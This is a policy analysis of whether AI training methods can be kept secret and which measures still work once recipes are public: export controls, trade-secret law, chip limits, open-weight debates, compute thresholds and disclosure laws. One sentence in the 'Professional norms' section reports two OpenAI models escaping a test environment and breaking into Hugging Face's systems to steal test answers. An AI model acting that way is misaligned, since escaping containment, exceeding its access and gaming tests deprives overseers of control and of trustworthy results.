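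An order in June 2026 showed how disruptive a broad rule about foreigners can be. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted those employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Commerce ended the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

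The order concerned finished models, but Commerce might have defended it by arguing that foreigners can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. Giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, a model's answers wouldn't release the technology behind it just because someone could laboriously train another model on them. An Anthropic customer sued, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

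A rule like this for training methods would be harder to comply with than one for finished models. Anthropic could switch off a model, but it can't make its researchers forget methods they routinely discuss at work.

### Trade-secret law

Under trade-secret law, a company can sue an employee who takes confidential files, or a rival that knowingly uses them. Prosecutors can also bring charges, as they did against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. But the law doesn't forbid a competitor from discovering the same method independently, or from working it out by studying a product it obtained lawfully. It also doesn't stop people from using the general skill they gained in an earlier job, which includes much tacit knowledge.

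The law also offers little protection once a secret is widely known. The DVD industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner and others for spreading the method that protected films from copying. A California court ordered them to stop, and the state's Supreme Court held that such an order didn't necessarily violate free speech. But in 2004 an appeals court threw the order out because the industry hadn't shown that the method was still secret when the first judge issued it. A laboratory could lose a training secret the same way, even if the person who first posted it had broken the law. It could still sue that person for damages, but it couldn't expect a court to stop everyone else from using or sharing the secret.

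A more basic problem with using trade-secret law to protect public safety is that the owner decides what stays secret. The law cannot stop a company from publishing its own methods, even dangerous ones. When DeepSeek published how it trained R1, no competitor or government could have used trade-secret law to prevent it.

### Classification and licensing

Outside the nuclear field, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It could gain that control by funding the research or, as Aschenbrenner expected, by bringing the laboratories into a government project. No government appears to have classified general research on training language models or required a licence for it.

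The nearest case to restricting training know-how involves cryptography research done with AI. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive work of this kind. It might also limit what commercial users can do and ask to see important findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Reuters couldn't establish whether the NSA wants formal rules, or who would enforce them.

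Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

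The NSA has a stronger case for restricting cryptography research than any agency would have for restricting general training methods. An attack on a common encryption system can do harm as soon as someone with a suitable computer learns of it, and programmers may need years to replace the system. A better data mixture does no harm until somebody trains a model and misuses it. Castro opposes the restrictions even for cryptography, because defenders also need to find the weaknesses. If the NSA can't keep a few specific attacks secret for long, a much broader attempt to restrict research on training is unlikely to succeed.

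Governments have gone further with finished models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a de facto American licensing system that grew out of an executive order in June. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Extending the system to research papers would probably lead to a court challenge. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which backed Bernstein, has already called the current approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional.

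### Professional norms

Researchers can agree to withhold research details without a law requiring it. In 2021, after the argument over GPT-2, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, issued recommendations on responsible publication. It asked researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers, and research managers to consider those consequences early in a project. It also suggested that conferences review potentially dangerous papers separately. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had already required authors to include a broader impact statement in 2020, but it replaced the statement with a checklist the following year.

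These recommendations are mostly about thinking before publishing. They don't list methods to keep secret, and nobody has to report whether they comply. A paper can discuss misuse thoughtfully and still describe the full training method.

Review inside a company is easier to enforce, because an employee who ignores it can lose their job. Google DeepMind's six-month delay on strategic papers is the clearest example. But its scientists described the aim as protecting the company's lead, so the delay is poor evidence that laboratories follow a safety norm. OpenAI and Microsoft have cited both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. When both motives favour secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether a company would have withheld information for safety alone.

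The GPT-2 episode is a better test, because the people who copied the model stood to gain attention by releasing it. Connor Leahy kept his copy private, but the students at Brown University released theirs. A norm of this kind fails if one group breaks it. If each of n groups independently has a probability q of holding back, the chance that all of them do so is

P = qⁿ.

If each group has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret (q = 0.9), three groups all keep it 73 per cent of the time, but 13 groups, the number of companies in the 2025 transparency index, do so only 25 per cent of the time. Real developers don't act independently, since government pressure can restrain all of them at once and one publication can persuade the rest to publish too. The calculation also overestimates secrecy, because some groups, such as the K2 Team, publish recipes on purpose.

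AI developers do not appear to have made any agreement in 2025 or 2026 to withhold general research on capabilities. The statement whose name most suggests one is "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories urged the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of steering the pace of automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to pause or to stop publishing. The statement came after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test (Fortune, 2026). The signatories were worried about losing control of AI, which a ban on papers would do little to prevent.

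The pause in cryptography research is the best recent evidence that rivals can hold back together. Three competitors stopped the same line of work, apparently without a legal order. OpenAI and Anthropic also said on 5 December that they were restricting their customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used encryption. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The subject was narrow, the danger was easy to explain, few companies had models good enough to matter, and a powerful agency asked for the pause. None of the three had to give up its main business, as they would if they paused research on better training. That pause would also need the cooperation of Chinese developers, whom the NSA can't simply ask to stop.

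### What could stay private

Methods that are already public can't be made secret again. An inventor can choose to keep a new general method private for a time, and export rules could then slow its transfer abroad. The secret is hardest to keep after the company releases a product that depends on it. Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that training a model to reason was worth the effort, and an export rule could have kept that from them only by preventing the announcement.

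Data and practice problems are easier to keep secret than ideas. A competitor might think of training a model on real software repairs, but would still have to build test environments like the ones Microsoft built. Contracts and trade-secret law suit such collections because they have an owner, copying them requires access to the files, and a court can recognise a stolen copy. Keeping them private makes it more expensive for a competitor to catch up, but not impossible, especially now that AI agents can build many of the environments.

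Tacit knowledge spreads when the people who have it change employers. A government could restrict where they work, and the BIS warning of 2025 already does so for some military uses. A broader rule would hurt American laboratories, which employ many foreigners and could lose some of them to competitors abroad. It might also make know-how spread faster if experienced people left before the rule took effect.

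The most promising candidates for restriction are complete packages for giving an existing model a dangerous ability, including the practice tasks, the scoring program and the settings. Few people have a legitimate use for them, and applying them to downloaded weights takes few resources. They resemble the gun files in the export rules, which require a machine but little skill to use. Harmful packages are easier to identify for some dangers than for others. Tasks about making a pathogen more infectious are easy to recognise, but tasks about finding bugs in software could train a model either to repair programs or to attack them.

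## What can release policy control if the recipe is public?

Governments have little hope of taking back know-how that is already public, so most of their policies target things a recipe doesn't provide. They can limit who buys advanced chips, restrict the release of weights, impose extra requirements on large training runs, and require developers to secure unreleased models and report what they are doing. A public recipe undermines some of these policies much more than others.

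### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions make sense if engineers who know how to train a frontier model still can't do it without thousands of such chips. In that case, publishing the recipe makes chips more important, because they may be almost the only thing a rival still lacks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this reasoning in an essay that Anthropic published in July 2026. He argues that China can make few advanced chips and so can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. His argument is about who leads, and publishing a training method doesn't remove a lead in chips. Chip controls are much less suited to keeping a country from gaining a particular dangerous ability, because the number of chips needed for any fixed ability keeps falling.

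Training a model to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips for 100 days, if each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for MAI-Thinking-1. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, reaching the same capability two years later would take only 3,200 chips over the same period. That many chips would be far easier for smugglers to assemble, or for a company to rent in a third country.

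Inspectors would have the same difficulty. backslashN describes Plan A, a proposed framework for an international agreement, whose designers thought algorithmic progress could safely be public as long as someone monitored every cluster large enough to exploit it. After Kaplan said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, backslashN worried that unmonitored clusters might already be, or soon become, large enough to train dangerous models. An agreement could cover smaller clusters, but inspectors would then have many more to find.

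Amodei says distillation is part of the reason Chinese models are so close behind American ones, and he wants the government to crack down on companies that do it on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that developers are also defending themselves. In October, Anthropic introduced new safeguards, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Measures like this protect a model's outputs, and they work equally well whether or not the training recipe is public.

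American chip policy has not moved steadily in one direction. The proposed GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued against the act in a meeting with President Trump, and that Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. The following month, the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

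### Closed weights and the rule of January 2025

When a developer withholds a model's weights, outsiders must wait until someone else trains and releases an equally good model, and a public recipe shortens that wait.

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights. The rule would have required a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. It also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

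The exemption for weaker closed models made sense because there is no point in guarding a model if foreigners can download a better one. But it also let open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, end the control on an American model by releasing a better one. At the lags measured in 2026, that would have taken three to seven months for a typical closed model.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so its effect was never tested. Commerce's later order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lasted 18 days. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

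### The American debate over open weights

The United States came closest to restricting open-weight models in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department had discussed adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

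On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter warning against "premature restrictions". The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common technique and asked the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts.

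OpenAI's position seemed to change within days. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) grouped it with Anthropic. By 27 July, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter but Anthropic had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, suggested Anthropic was using safety concerns to protect its business.

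Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He acknowledged that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He thought the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

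Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had said that Washington should embrace Chinese open models, not ban them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). On 28 July, after meeting two senators, he told reporters that American industry needs open weights for security and safety. Mark Warner, one of the senators, found his case compelling and doubted that "this is a genie we can put back in the bottle". Nvidia may gain from cheaper models, since customers could then spend more on hardware (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*).

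Both men opposed a ban. They disagree mainly about whether wide access to weights helps defenders more than attackers. Nvidia's letter uses the example of cybersecurity, where programmers can often repair a flaw once they know about it. Amodei's example is biology, where he thinks a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Both could be right about their own examples, which is a reason to test models for particular dangers instead of treating all open weights alike.

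The administration chose not to restrict open weights. On 4 August it showed AI companies a framework under which developers of the most capable closed American models would voluntarily submit them for government testing before release. Open-weight models from American companies were exempt, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, adds that Chinese open-weight models were exempt too.

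In September Mozilla said that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and that its narrower response included bans on government purchases and support for American open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants to go further and make safer American open-weight models a national priority.

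The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models, whose weights nobody can withdraw afterwards. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but also rejects exempting them from duties to reduce risk. The US government can't force Moonshot to submit a model for testing before publishing it, but it can require American companies to do so.

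### Between open and closed

A developer can also release a model in stages. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object to treating release as a choice between open and closed, because existing rules can't deal with models that nobody can recall. In the staged approach, the developer first tests the model privately, then gives it to a few partners, then offers it to the public through a monitored service, and publishes the weights last, if at all. The developer can stop or go back at any point before publishing the weights. According to *Media Monitor*, many experts favour this approach.

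OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Z.ai gave selected partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Staged release can give defenders a head start, but its length depends on rivals as well as the developer. If rivals need four months to match a model and release their own weights, a six-month partners-only stage gives defenders about four months. With Claude Mythos Preview, defenders had about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone.

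Vetted access means giving only approved users access to a model, or to a version of it with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave a handful of partners access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. The aim is to let people who maintain important software find its flaws before criminals can. The developer keeps the weights, so it can monitor how partners use the model and end their access.

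Someone has to choose the approved users, though, and the White House reportedly began doing so in July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story based on two anonymous sources, reports that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. Whoever chooses the users, a small company or a foreign hospital may struggle to get approved, while a large American bank probably won't.

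A public recipe doesn't give outsiders the weights behind a vetted service, so restricting access through such a service remains more effective after publication than a permanent ban on release would. The restriction still stops working once an equally good open-weight model appears. Data filtering, or the modular training that Amodei mentions, might reduce the danger when that happens.

### Compute thresholds

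Regulators often use training compute to decide which models to scrutinize, because developers can estimate it before training starts and it is much easier to measure than danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the label, and the Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users.

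California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, as did the withdrawn American export rule.

A fixed line would work well if a given amount of compute always produced about the same capability. It doesn't, because methods improve. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today takes

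C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

operations after t years. With g = 3, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The table follows one such capability, starting with a model just over California's line. It assumes the same chips as before, at $2 an hour.

| Years later | FLOP needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Cost of the run | Thresholds exceeded |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
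| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $139 million | EU, California, New York |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | $46 million | EU |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | $15 million | EU, narrowly |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | $5 million | None |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | $1.7 million | None |

The capability falls below a threshold T after

t = log(C₀ ÷ T) ÷ log g

years. For the EU's line that is 2.1 years at g = 3. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field, it is 1.3 years. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han's small experiments imply for public recipes and data alone, it is 3.6. A developer with good private methods would slip under the line first, and others would follow as its methods spread.

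By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used too little compute, even including post-training, to count as frontier models under California or New York law. If any Anthropic model has exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the company still has to publish a safety framework. But when it releases one of the smaller models, it wouldn't have to publish the reports that California requires for each new frontier model.

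The same compute thresholds will also cover more and more models that nobody is worried about, because companies keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk because some large models pose little danger and some smaller ones could pose a lot.

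The Commission can amend the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027. But regulators would have to choose whether the threshold should track a fixed dangerous capability or the leading developers. To track a fixed capability, they would have to divide the threshold by three each year, and after four years every team with $1.7 million to spend on a run would have to comply. To track the leading developers, they could set the threshold relative to the largest current training run, say at a tenth of it, but it would then no longer cover old capabilities just as they become cheap.

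### Thresholds based on capability or on the developer

A regulator could instead judge a model by what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes one test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much more often those with help succeed. Many developers already name the abilities they would consider intolerable without better safeguards. A threshold based on abilities applies equally whether the model came from a secret recipe, a public recipe or distillation.

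The test has practical disadvantages. Nobody can run it until a model exists, and officials need some other way to decide which models to examine. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a model that passes with a little computing power could fail with more. A well-funded attacker who has downloaded the weights could use more computing power than the testers did.

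The White House framework is based partly on capability. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" results in cybersecurity and hacking. People familiar with the talks told Ramkumar that companies and officials might interpret that phrase differently. The same people expected the framework to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta.

Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss. More efficient training wouldn't get around such limits, because loss measures how good the pretrained model is, however much compute it took. But, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so such a limit would have treated GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 as identical because they share a base model.

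The remaining option is to regulate large developers rather than individual models. California and New York do this in part, reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Unlike training compute, revenue doesn't fall when training becomes more efficient. If the states dropped the compute test and kept the revenue test, all of Anthropic's new models would be covered. But a small company or university that trained a dangerous model from a public recipe would not be covered. New York exempts accredited colleges outright, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

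Combining the tests seems better than relying on any one. Regulators can use developer size to identify the companies to watch, compute to get early notice of a large run, and capability tests to decide how strict the rules for a finished model should be. This approach would still not cover a small foreign team that keeps its work secret.

### Security of unreleased models

Protecting a laboratory's weights makes sense only if thieves couldn't easily produce something similar themselves. If the recipe is secret, they might not be able to make such a model at all. Weights are still worth stealing when the recipe is public, because they save thieves the cost and time of training, which for the first model in the table means $139 million in chips and more than three months. Few groups could pay for that run. Weights also contain what the model learned from private data and practice problems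 that no published recipe would supply.

Publishing its general methods can make a company's security easier to organise, because the company can then concentrate on guarding the weights. Security can't stop a rival from training its own model, so it can only protect the developer's lead. A few extra months of lead may be very valuable when defenders are using the model to fix software.

Laws on securing model weights vary. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and the machines it runs on. California makes large developers describe publicly how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. In New York, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). California's law has the same condition.

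Under the two state laws, a developer may not have to report the theft of a model until somebody has been hurt. This threshold is strange, because if a criminal group steals a model, a warning is most useful on the day of the theft, when software makers and police can still prepare. The EU's voluntary code of practice is better here, since companies that sign it agree to report stolen weights within five days.

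### Duties to disclose

Disclosure rules depend least on keeping the recipe secret, because a developer loses nothing by describing an already public method to an official. Secrecy matters only when the developer knows something its rivals don't, so each law has to specify who may see which information.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
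| Told to the public | Summary of training data | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model |
| Told to officials | Technical documentation on request, serious incidents | Critical incidents within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | Registration, critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Protection of trade secrets | Officials must keep them confidential; the public summary can be general | Companies may redact published documents; incident reports are exempt from public records law | Companies may redact published documents; incident reports are exempt from public records law |

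The EU asks for the most information about training. Developers must prepare documentation for the Commission's AI Office that covers a model's architecture and number of parameters, its training methods and main design choices, where the data came from and how the developer selected it, and the compute used. Good documentation would fill many of the gaps in published reports. The public gets only a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models that publish their weights and architecture are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

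The American laws mainly address danger. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer can comply without revealing its data mixture or learning rate. In California, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company that redacts a public document must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

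New York followed California's law closely but added a shorter deadline and a permanent office. Large developers must register with that office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, by 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that the Illinois law also starts in 2027. The attorney general set up an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new state research centre will help review companies' safety frameworks. Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November, as 張 notes in the same article.

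There is little sign so far that regulation has made more of the recipe public. In 2025 Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't. Most of the difference came from information about products already in use, such as usage policies. The study was done before the Commission could impose fines, and documentation that only officials can read wouldn't raise the score.

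### Can confidential reporting work?

A developer could give overseers the details in confidence and let them publish only their conclusions. EU law already allows this, and METR's review of Anthropic is the best test so far. No one has reported that anything reached a rival, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The public would have to take a great deal on trust. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If experts can interpret the same evidence differently, one confidential reviewer isn't enough. A second team with the same access could at least tell the public whether it agreed.

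Anthropic has proposed something like this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It also published figures on how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power. Unlike a legal duty, though, a voluntary arrangement leaves the company free to drop a check, as it did with one that METR had planned.

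Leaks become more likely as more people read the evidence, and New York's research centre is due to bring together more than 80 researchers. Officials can limit the risk by asking for less evidence. To apply a compute threshold, they need a compute figure and a way to check it. To judge how dangerous a model is, they need access to it and enough computing power to test it properly. They need details of training methods for only a few questions, such as how quickly AI is speeding up a company's research.

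Officials who set compute thresholds may have the greatest need to see such details. If a company finds a method that makes training three times as efficient, a compute limit becomes three times as loose for that company, and nobody outside knows. A confidential report of the gain would let a regulator adjust the limit without describing the method to anyone else. Publishing the adjustment could still alert rivals to the gain, so the regulator might do better to revise its limits on a fixed schedule without giving reasons.
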